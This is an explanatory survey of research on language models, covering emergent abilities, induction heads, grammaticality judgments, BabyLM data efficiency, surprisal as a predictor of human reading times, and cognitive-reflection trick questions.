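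The split in scores was mostly between runs that had learned the answer format and runs that had not, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge than it might seem. Guessing earns 25%, and the runs near 0% had failed to learn to answer with one of the listed options. The comparison of sizes is also imperfect, because the larger model went through the training data five times and the smaller one only twice. But more questions in the mixture could make up for size. When questions were more than 20% of the mixture, every restart of the smaller model scored around chance or better.

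The result complicates the idea of a loss threshold. Across the 80 seeds, the general training loss had a smooth distribution with one peak, but the MMLU scores formed two clusters. Models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ in whether they have an ability, at least near the point where it appears. The common curve that Du and colleagues found might still describe the average run.

Random seeds can also affect which rule a network learns. In a third experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. From "The dog that can't swim can run", the correct rule gives "Can the dog that can't swim run?" and the other gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" Three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences that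 distinguish the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but a few scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

It is unclear how much luck matters in ordinary pre-training. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages of training regardless of the random seed, although some runs differed substantially.

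### Sudden changes under a smooth average

Average loss can hide sudden learning, whereas an all-or-nothing score can make gradual learning look sudden. If a model acquires 100 skills at different moments, and each one suddenly lowers the average loss by 0.01, the loss curve will look smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looked for such sudden drops in a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers.

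They first grouped the digits of the answers by how the loss on each digit changed during training. The groups mostly matched the digits' places, such as tens or hundreds, but did not separate the digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. Even in the best group, only 51.4% of the digits needed one. Grouping the digits without regard to carrying would be expected to give a similar share, since about half of random sums carry into the hundreds.

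A digit's loss may fall because the network has learned several things at once, so the team then separated these effects. Each training step changes all the weights, and that change can be treated as a movement through a space with one dimension per weight. This movement combines movements in many directions, just as a walk north-east combines a walk north with a walk east. The team calculated how much each direction contributed to the change in loss on each digit, and grouped the digits that benefited from the same direction at the same time. In the best group, 97.3% of the digits now needed a carry. More than a third of the groups (35.5%) changed suddenly after the overall loss had levelled off, but no such groups appeared in the ordinary loss curves.

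The 97.3% is the best result among many groups, and the researchers knew in advance that carrying was a skill to look for. They also applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where it found groups that matched grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This evidence is weaker because nobody has a list of the skills that Wikipedia requires, and the researchers chose the final labels partly by hand.

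### How an induction head works

The best-understood abrupt change is the one in which a model learns to use what came earlier in a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied it in 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This measure covers any benefit from earlier text, not only learning a task from worked examples. Because it is a difference between two losses, the argument about all-or-nothing metrics does not apply.

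In models with more than one layer, this benefit was below 0.15 until they had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By about 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4, where it stayed. The geometric mean of the probability that the models gave the right token was at most 16% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th before the change, and about 49% higher afterwards. The change also produced a small bump in the loss curve.

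Components called induction heads formed in the same period. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Induction takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again:

1. The first head copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that "Mrs" came before.
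2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position marked as following "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" there and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence that was not in the training data, so they amount to a simple rule with variables. Researchers later found attention heads that do something similar with abstract roles instead of particular tokens.

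The models' errors also fit this mechanism. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys" after the change, because the name had already appeared. But they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause the improvement. Induction heads normally require combining heads from two layers, which one-layer transformers cannot do, and the one-layer models never gained much from context. When the team changed the architecture so that a single head could match on both a token and the one before it, one-layer models learned to use context and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

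The evidence for large models is mostly based on timing. The team had only about 15 saved copies of each model and did not remove any heads. Perhaps the models were learning to combine layers in general, which would produce both induction heads and other ways of using context. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) supports the link with a more controlled experiment on a simpler task, in which the loss suddenly dropped to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Even so, the individual parts may change gradually. Barez and colleagues report that in controlled settings many heads develop slowly, and their combined effect produces the sharp change.

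This jump depends on having a second layer and enough training, and has little to do with the number of parameters. Among models with more than one layer, those of very different sizes benefited about equally from context.

### Whether in-context learning explains the other abilities

*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) argues that in-context learning explains many emergent abilities. Testers often put worked examples in the prompt, so a high score may reflect the model's skill at using examples more than an ability at the task itself. Lu and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments that accounted for such effects and concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

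For example, a model might turn "plepa" into "apple" without a separate ability to unscramble words, because its training data included the word and similar puzzles, and it can follow the pattern of the examples in its prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) summarises two reasons why, on this account, larger models would do better: they improve predictably at using examples, and they benefit more from post-training on instructions.

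In-context learning could also explain GPT-3's success at digit matrices, even though the task is described as zero-shot. The prompts contained no worked examples, but the two complete rows of each grid serve much the same purpose.

But the explanation leaves open why larger models are better at using examples. The basic ability that Olsson and colleagues measured appeared within about 5 billion tokens of training and was no stronger in larger models. Du and colleagues trained all their models on at least 33 billion tokens and included worked examples in the MMLU prompts, yet the models whose loss was above the threshold still scored no better than chance. Those models probably already had induction heads, so they must have lacked something else. The term "in-context learning" also covers everything from repeating a name to finding the rule in a grid, so saying that a model solved a grid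 by in-context learning does not explain how it found the rule.

Later experiments suggest that in-context learning consists of several abilities that models acquire separately. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), small transformers had to infer a task from examples instead of copying an earlier answer. They learned to do this in several phases, each with its own internal circuit, whereas induction heads appear in a single phase.

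Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found a similar division using a continuous measure of error. They trained transformers to predict sequences of points. Each sequence had its own label and followed its own mathematical rule. The sequences interrupted one another and later resumed. To predict the first point after an interruption, a model had to use the label. From the second point on, it could also use the point it had just seen. The models learned to predict the second point much earlier in training than the first, and used completely different circuits for the two. Daniels and colleagues saw a comparable gap in the training of OLMo, an open language model, which learned to continue a translation before it learned to start one.

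### What emergence would require inside the network

For Krakauer and colleagues, a jump in a score is not enough to show emergence, even under a smooth metric. They also require a simpler description of what happens inside the network. They list five possible signs of emergence, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more components produces a new internal organisation.
- The organisation changes rapidly at a critical point.
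- The network compresses information and uses the compressed form.
- It develops a small set of building blocks that it can combine.
- What it learned for one task helps with different tasks.

They apply a stricter standard for emergence to language models than to gases because the complexity has different sources. The molecules of a gas are nearly identical and follow simple rules, so its large-scale behaviour comes from their interaction. Training adjusts each weight of a language model individually, so the model may have absorbed an ability piece by piece from its text. Sudden success would not be enough to make the ability emergent, since an ordinary computer program may also fail until its last loop is in place and then work perfectly.

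A possible example is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. This would be emergence without an increase in scale. But Krakauer and colleagues note that another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and that there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

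Induction heads seem to come closer to the standard. The two-step description predicts what a model will do with new text, including the model's mistake about Mrs Potter, without reference to individual weights. It also correctly predicts the effect of changing the architecture. However, it covers only a small part of what a large model does, and the loss threshold on MMLU has no comparable description.

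Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes almost the opposite view. He argues that neural networks' abilities are emergent because nobody can work them out from the behaviour of individual neurons, so one has to train a network to see what it will be able to do. In his view, the debates about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss this. He supports his argument with a finding that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion can affect the result as much as choosing all the weights again, which fits the variation between seeds.

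This definition covers nearly everything a large network does, including abilities that improve smoothly, so it can't help explain why some scores jump and others don't. Induction heads are also a partial counterexample, since researchers studied the parts of small networks and worked out how this ability arises.

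## Judging grammar, and how much text it takes

Language models nearly always write grammatical sentences, even though they are not explicitly taught grammar during pre-training. Linguists disagree about whether the models can also tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, as speakers of a language can. Two teams tested the same versions of GPT-3 on much the same sentences and reached opposite conclusions. One team asked the models to judge the sentences, and the other compared the probabilities the models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical ones.

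### Asking for a verdict

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) used 80 English sentences, ten for each of eight constructions. Half broke a rule. In "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves", "themselves" does not match "foreman". "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did" sounds fine at first, but it compares a number of couples with one woman. Some of the hardest sentences used centre embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another. "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen" needs another verb, such as "won" after "hired". The other constructions involved subject-verb agreement, surplus pronouns, words such as "ever" that need a negative, and the order of adjectives and adverbs.

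The team asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, in random order. They also recruited 80 native speakers online. Each person judged all ten sentences of a single construction, ten times per sentence.

| Model | Answered "yes" | Right overall | Right on good sentences | Right on bad sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
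| text-davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82% | 32% |

The last two columns follow from the first two because exactly half of the sentences were good. A model that always answered "yes" would score 50% overall, and text-davinci-003 did little better. None of the models beat chance on the bad sentences, whereas people scored well above it. The two davinci models are the same size, so the rise in "yes" answers from 60% to 89% came with post-training, not with size.

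The models also answered inconsistently. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its majority answer. People were more consistent on the ungrammatical sentences, and became more consistent and more accurate as the sentences were repeated. Part of this difference may come from the way models produce answers. At default settings, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 will answer "no" about twice in ten attempts, without any change in the model itself. People could remember their earlier answers, and they had a hundred chances to work out what was wrong with one kind of sentence.

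### Comparing probabilities

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that the question tests knowledge of what "grammatically correct" means as well as grammar. They therefore matched each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the relevant feature, forming what linguists call a minimal pair, and checked which of the two the model gave a higher probability.

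The two methods can give different results for the same model. Take the pair "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and "The key to the cabinets are on the table", with invented probabilities:

| What the researcher measures | Version with "is" | Version with "are" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verb after "The key to the cabinets" | 0.12 | 0.04 | Right |
| Probability of answering "yes" when asked | 0.80 | 0.70 | "Yes" to both, so half right |

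If "on the table" is equally likely after either verb, the first sentence is three times as probable as the second, and the model passes. When asked about each sentence, the same model is more likely to answer "yes" than "no" to both. Its probability of "yes" is lower for the bad sentence, but not by enough to change the answer. If asked ten times about each sentence, it would also answer "no" two or three times to each, which would look like indecision.

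The GPT-3 models scored at or near 100% under the probability method on every construction except centre embedding, where people also did badly (47.1% correct). Across all the sentences, people accepted a sentence more often when the models assigned it a higher probability than its partner. The correlation was 0.74 for text-davinci-002 and 0.67 for text-davinci-003. These correlations are weaker evidence of human-like errors than they might seem, because people and models that both judge most sentences correctly will agree on most of them anyway.

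Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the labels. Many speakers use "themselves" for one person, and 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella's team had marked as wrong. They then asked the models to judge the sentences again, with the same instruction people had received, to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The lean towards "yes" disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. The two davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

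This last result is the strongest part of the reply because people and models did the same task. But the sentences had been public for some time, so they might have been in the newer models' training data.

### Why no cut-off separates good from bad

Dentella's team replied that a probability is not a judgement, because the researcher decides that "less probable" means "ungrammatical". They also saw a paradox in calling models human-like based on a test that nobody can give to a human. Evelina Leivada and colleagues added that people can judge a sentence without seeing the sentence it is paired with. If probability reflected grammar, they argued, some probability value should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

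Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why no such value should exist. A sentence is probable if people often want to say what it means, and if it says so correctly. They write the probability of a sentence s as:

P(s) = sum over m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here m is the message, and g records whether the speaker expresses it grammatically. Suppose that speakers make an error with a small probability e, and that there are K possible errors. The formula then gives approximately:

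correct version = P(m) × (1 − e)

version with one error = P(m) × (1 − e) × e/K

Both sentences in a minimal pair express the same message, so P(m) cancels and the correct sentence is K/e times as probable. With ten possible errors and an error rate of 1%, it is 1,000 times as probable. But if a good sentence expresses a message 10,000 times rarer than the message of a bad one, the good sentence will be one-tenth as probable. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

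Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Llama 3 with 70 billion chose the grammatical sentence in a pair about 80% of the time. When the team instead mixed all the sentences together, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time (guessing would give 50% on either test), even after corrections for length and common words.

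So the lack of a cut-off does not show that a model has not learned grammar. It remains unclear how people judge a sentence without a partner to compare it with, and whether models have anything similar. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for something similar inside six open models. They made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a probe to tell the originals from the copies using the model's internal signals. The probe separated linguists' examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than probability did. It did worse than probability at spotting sentences that were grammatical but implausible, which suggests that it was picking up grammar in particular. A probe can't show that the model uses this information when it writes or answers a question.

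### Whether size improves the verdicts

Dentella's team prompted models again to see whether a larger one would do better. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024), they tested Google's Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on 40 sentences from four of the constructions, ten times each. They list the models' sizes as 137 billion, 175 billion and 1.5 trillion parameters, although OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4. They compared the models with the 80 people from the first experiment, in which ten people had judged each construction.

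ChatGPT-4 scored 80.3% and people 76.1%. Its lead came entirely from the grammatical sentences, of which it accepted 93.5%. This implies that it correctly rejected about 67% of the ungrammatical ones, where people did better. ChatGPT-4 also changed its answer between repetitions more often than people did (12.5% against 9.6%). The team found no significant difference in accuracy between ChatGPT-4 and people when it counted only the majority answer to each sentence. Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 did about equally well, and both were worse than ChatGPT-4.

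The team concluded that size matters but probably can't close the gap alone. Their evidence about size comes from a single comparison, between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, because Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 are too close in size to expect much difference. ChatGPT-4 also differed from ChatGPT-3.5 in its training data and perhaps in its post-training, and the team tested it seven months later, after they had put the sentences online. They acknowledge most of this. In the rerun by Hu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat people when it had to answer C or N. A different way of answering, or a minor update to the model, may therefore have improved performance as much as the supposed eightfold increase in parameters.

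Wang and colleagues trained the probes on English and tested them in six other languages. The probes ranked a good sentence above a bad one more often in Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 than in the 2-billion-parameter version, by 4 to 14 percentage points depending on the language. With plain probabilities, the gain was at most 2 points, and there was none in Japanese. The larger Gemma evidently held more information about grammar than was reflected in its probabilities, so looking only at probabilities would underestimate the effect of size. The gains were smaller between two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the probe did not improve at all in Russian.

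### Analysing sentences as linguists do

A speaker can reject a bad sentence without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested language models on this kind of explanation in *Large linguistic models*, a paper they later extended to newer models. They wrote 120 new problems and gave them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers, with each mark decided by majority.

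Most of the problems required a tree diagram showing which words belong together. "Eliza wanted her cast out", for example, needs two trees, one in which "her cast" is a plaster cast and another in which Eliza wants a woman expelled. The tree for "When do you think she will arrive?" has to show that "when" belongs with "arrive", even though it has moved to the front of the sentence.

| Task | o1 | The other three models |
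|---|---|---|
| Draw both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw a sentence with a phrase inside another of the same type | 87% | about 36% |
| Show where a moved word came from | 93% | 20% to 27% |
| State where a sound rule applies | 63% | under 14% |

The second task tests recursion, the embedding of phrases within phrases of the same type. One sentence was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented." Asked to add another layer, o1 changed the middle to "the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote", which is correct though barely readable. Such sentences are so rare in real text that o1 is unlikely to have copied the pattern from many examples. However, o1 was worse than the other models at identifying recursion, missing it in three of the 30 sentences while the others identified it in all of them.

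For the sound rules, each problem listed 40 words of an invented language. One list included "affo", "pozzija", "kurx" and "hao". The f and z are double between vowels, but the x at the end of "kurx" and the h at the start of "hao" are single. o1's answer was correct: these hissing or breathy consonants double between vowels. Llama's answer was that consonants double before any vowel, but the h in "hao" comes before a vowel and is single. GPT-4's answer was that they double before unstressed vowels, although the list did not mark stress.

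The invented words rule out memorised answers, though the models must have learned how to write such rules from linguistics textbooks. The results are hard to compare with human performance because Beguš and colleagues did not give people the same problems. Most fluent speakers could not draw a syntax tree, so a model's failure on this test is weak evidence that it doesn't know English grammar.

The experiment also gives little evidence that more parameters help, because the very large Llama did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at showing movement. Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1's advantage comes from reasoning in writing before it answers. Its post-training may also have contributed, and this experiment can't separate the two.

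### Which failures remain

Centre embedding used to be the construction language models handled worst, and it is now one of those they handle best. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested comprehension of sentences with two clauses nested inside a third. People were right 32.3% of the time, while GPT-5 and o3 were right 98% of the time. Llama models with 11 and 90 billion parameters scored 62% and 88%. As models have improved on this construction, their accuracy has moved further from people's.

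Newer models still lean towards one answer, but it is no longer always "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reworded questions with neutral options, labelled A and B, to ask for "yes" or "no". In English, this raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203% in five models, including GPT-4o. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme leanings in current reasoning models too, some towards "yes" and others towards "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which covers ten leading models and 1.35 million trials, found that the cause varied by model and could be a preference for the word itself, for whichever option came first, or for agreeing with the statement. These experiments concerned logic, moral dilemmas and other subjects, but the same leanings would distort judgments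 about grammar.

Models can also miss grammatical errors while they reason. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased two sentences before comparing them. The paraphrases kept the meaning but removed the error, so the model accepted the ungrammatical sentence. Other weaknesses depend on the language. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4 on questions where one question word serves two joined clauses, as in "What did Anna buy and Peter sell?" GPT-4 rated 83% of the English sets correctly, but 29% of the Norwegian sets.

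Nobody seems to have tested the models of 2026 on the original 80 sentences with each sentence repeated ten times, so it is unclear how much their answers still vary from one repetition to the next.

### What a child hears and what a model reads

Large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many words as a child, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). A child who heard 20,000 words a day would reach 100 million, the upper estimate for learning a language, at about age 14. Hearing the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 at that rate would take well over a million years.

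In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on either 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers supply text that includes transcribed speech and children's books. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that they raised the share of child-oriented material from 39% in the first year to 70% in the second. The rules allow ten passes through the text but set no limit on computation. The 2026 edition added Dutch and Chinese. The main grammar test is BLiMP, a collection of about 67,000 minimal pairs in English. The challenge also compares the models with people's reading times and with the order in which children learn words.

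*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in May 2026 was 80.75%, from a model in the 100-million-word class. Hu and colleagues reported a similar score, about 80%, for Llama 3, which was trained on about a hundred thousand times as much text. Their figure covers other collections besides BLiMP, so the two models may not be exactly equal. Still, most of what minimal pairs measure seems learnable from about as many words as a child encounters. The extra trillions of tokens must mainly improve other things, such as knowledge of the world.

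### What helps when text is short

With so little text, extra parameters hardly help. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained several models on the same 10 million words:

| Model | Parameters | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 705 million | 69.1% |
| Llama design | 360 million | 68.9% |
| Small Llama, taught by the two larger models | 58 million | 70.2% |
| Small Llama, taught by text alone | 58 million | 68.8% |

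Without teachers, the small model scored within half a point of a model with twelve times as many parameters after the same number of passes through the text. Training the small model with teachers, a method called distillation, helped slightly more than the extra parameters did. In distillation, the small model learns from the probabilities its teachers assign to every possible next token, as well as from the token that actually came next.

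The kind of text made a much larger difference. Models trained on 10 million words of BabyLM text scored 7 to 8 points higher on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. But the models trained on the encyclopedia scored 17 to 22 points higher at keeping track of objects as they move about in a story. Judging training data by a single score is therefore risky.

Changes to the training task have also helped. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word class learned by filling in hidden words, with the choice of hidden words adjusted during training. Other strong entries combined this task with ordinary next-token prediction. The top two of 18 teams in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) also used networks that read the words on both sides of a gap. Such a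 network can learn from the end of a sentence as well as its beginning, so it probably learns more from each sentence. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) adds that recombining the data in new ways can partly make up for having less of it.

These successes weaken the argument that grammar must be innate because children hear too little to learn it. They don't refute it, since even the best English model in May 2026 got about one pair in five wrong, and guessing would get half right. The winning methods also don't much resemble how children learn. Children don't hear the end of a sentence before the middle, or the same 10 million words ten times. Starting with simple text and moving on to harder text, an idea that did come from childhood, helped less in the first year than new training methods and extra passes through the data.

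## Whether larger models make the mistakes that people make

Models that get better at a task people find hard can become less human-like, as with nested sentences. To see when this happens, researchers need measures of human difficulty that apply to models of many sizes, such as how long people look at each word, which wrong answers they give to trick questions, and how readily they accept a bad argument for a believable conclusion.

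### Surprisal and reading time

Readers slow down at unexpected words. After "The children went outside to", most people would look longer at "vote" than at "play". A common explanation is that readers constantly predict what comes next and have more work to do when a prediction fails. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(word | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base two. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. If a model splits a word into several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals. Apart from the unit, a token's surprisal is the loss that pre-training reduces, so models with a lower loss give ordinary text a lower surprisal on average.

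*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reviews evidence that surprisal from language models predicts reading times in eleven languages. In a set of 2.2 million English measurements, each extra bit of surprisal added about the same amount of reading time.

In early studies, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the opposite in 17 newer models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time at their own pace, and from the eye movements of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

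They first predicted each reading time from simple facts such as the word's length and position in the sentence. Then they added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved. In every model family and for both sets of readers, the smallest model improved the prediction most, and the improvement shrank as the models grew. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons.

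### Why better predictors fit people worse

The larger models mispredicted reading times mainly on names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, so its surprisal predicts almost no delay. But people do slow down at names, perhaps because a name brings many associations to mind.

An example with invented numbers shows how this worsens the fit for other words too. Suppose that readers spend an extra 30 milliseconds on "Presley" and 20 on "and". A small model gives the two words surprisals of 3 bits and 2 bits, so a rate of 10 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. A large model gives them 1 bit and 2 bits. The rate with the smallest squared error is now 14 milliseconds per bit, which predicts too little time for "Presley" (14 milliseconds) and too much for "and" (28 milliseconds). Oh and Schuler found both errors in real data, where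 the larger models predicted too little time for names and too much for words such as conjunctions.

Oh and Schuler at first thought that, beyond a certain point, the amount of training text mattered less than the number of parameters. They changed their view after a more controlled experiment, reported in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023). It used eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Most of them predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens. Size made no systematic difference at that point, but after all 300 billion tokens, every increase in size made the predictions worse.

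They also trained eight smaller networks, the largest of which matched the smallest Pythia. Among the very smallest, more parameters improved the fit to human readers. The trend reversed at a network with only two layers, which is tiny by present standards, and larger models fit less well. The best fit came after two billion tokens of training, which is still more than ten times as much text as people need to learn a language.

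*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) connects the effects of model size and training text. All the models learned to predict rare words late in training, and the larger ones predicted them more accurately. The fit to reading times worsened most on those words. A person who has seen a rare word a few times can't predict it as well as a large model trained on thousands of examples of it.

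### Rescaled probabilities and earlier layers

Perhaps large models predict much the same words as people but with too much confidence. Researchers can reduce that confidence by raising each probability to a power below one and rescaling the results to add up to one. With a power of one half, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the surprisal of the likelier word rises from 0.15 to 0.42 bits.

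*Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) reports that the method works, but questions in its subtitle whether it does so for the "right reasons". One of its tests rescaled only words that the models read as several tokens. Rescaling adds surprisal to each likely piece of such a word, so the word's total surprisal can rise more than that of a single-token word. Part of the improvement may therefore come from how the tokenizer splits words and have little to do with how confident readers are.

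Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, looked for human-like predictions inside language models. A transformer normally makes its prediction from its last layer. The team converted the signals from each earlier layer into probabilities, skipping the layers after it. They did this for more than 20 open models with up to 66 billion parameters.

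For the ten stories, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of reading times more than three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. When the team used each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models generally fit the human data at least as well as smaller ones. But smaller models still better matched response times in a task where people chose which of two words could continue a story, and larger models still did worse in several of the 13 languages in a separate test.

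*The Depth of a Prediction* points out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer using the same human data on which they measured the fit. This could favour large models, because they have more layers and so more chances to produce a good fit by luck. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and the largest OPT model has 64. But luck probably can't explain the whole result. In most models with over a billion parameters, about 80% of the layers beat the best result from any final layer in the same family. The exceptions include one Pythia model in which no layer did so on the newspaper editorials.

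The early layers seem to fit human readers better because they use less context. Their surprisal resembled that of a model that uses only the previous word, and later layers resembled it less. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models whose predictions resemble those based on counts of short word sequences. Kuribayashi and colleagues describe large models as containing small, human-like ones. This is compatible with Oh and Schuler's result, since the later layers improve the early predictions and make them less like a reader's.

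People may use more context when a sentence is difficult. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites a recent finding that early layers fit ordinary reading better, while later layers fit the difficulty of complicated constructions. Which layer is most human-like therefore depends on what people are reading.

### How long reasoning models take

Reasoning models allow a more direct comparison with human response times. A researcher can count the tokens in a model's written reasoning and check whether the model writes more on problems that take people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a study of seven kinds of task, including arithmetic and syllogisms, in which the correlations between token counts and human response times ranged from 0.34 to 0.89.

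Some of this could be due to reading time, because longer questions take people longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between question length and human response times. When the analysis controlled for length, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still wrote more on the questions that people answered more slowly (p < 0.001).

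*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 reasons longer about sentences that people find hard, but also writes at excessive length about tasks that seem simple. The length of a model's reasoning can correlate with how hard people find a problem even if the model spends a different amount of effort than people do or uses the extra time differently.

### Trick questions with a tempting answer

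The cognitive reflection test measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) includes this question: a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. How much does the rice cooker cost?

The tempting answer is $160, which is 200 minus 40. But the food processor would then cost $200, and the two together would cost $360. If the rice cooker costs x dollars, the food processor costs x + 40, so:

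x + (x + 40) = 200

This gives x = 80. GPT-3 answered $160.

The published version of the research, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), compared 455 people with ten OpenAI models on 150 newly written questions. Some were price questions, some asked how long a larger team would take to do a proportionally larger job, and some asked when something that doubles every day would reach half its final size. The table shows the results for people and five of the models. Babbage, curie and davinci are successively larger versions of GPT-3.

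| Solver | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | about 5% | about 80% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smaller models mostly didn't understand the questions. Nearly all their correct answers were accidents, because they tended to repeat a number from the question, which happens to solve the team problems. A model has to partly understand a question before it can fall for the trap. The version of GPT-3 that beat students on the digit grids fell for it more often than people did.

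Size is a plausible cause of the rise in tempting answers, since all the davinci models, which differ only in their later training, gave them 70% to 90% of the time. Poor arithmetic is a less plausible cause, because text-davinci-003 got every price question right when Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than" so that simple subtraction became the right method.

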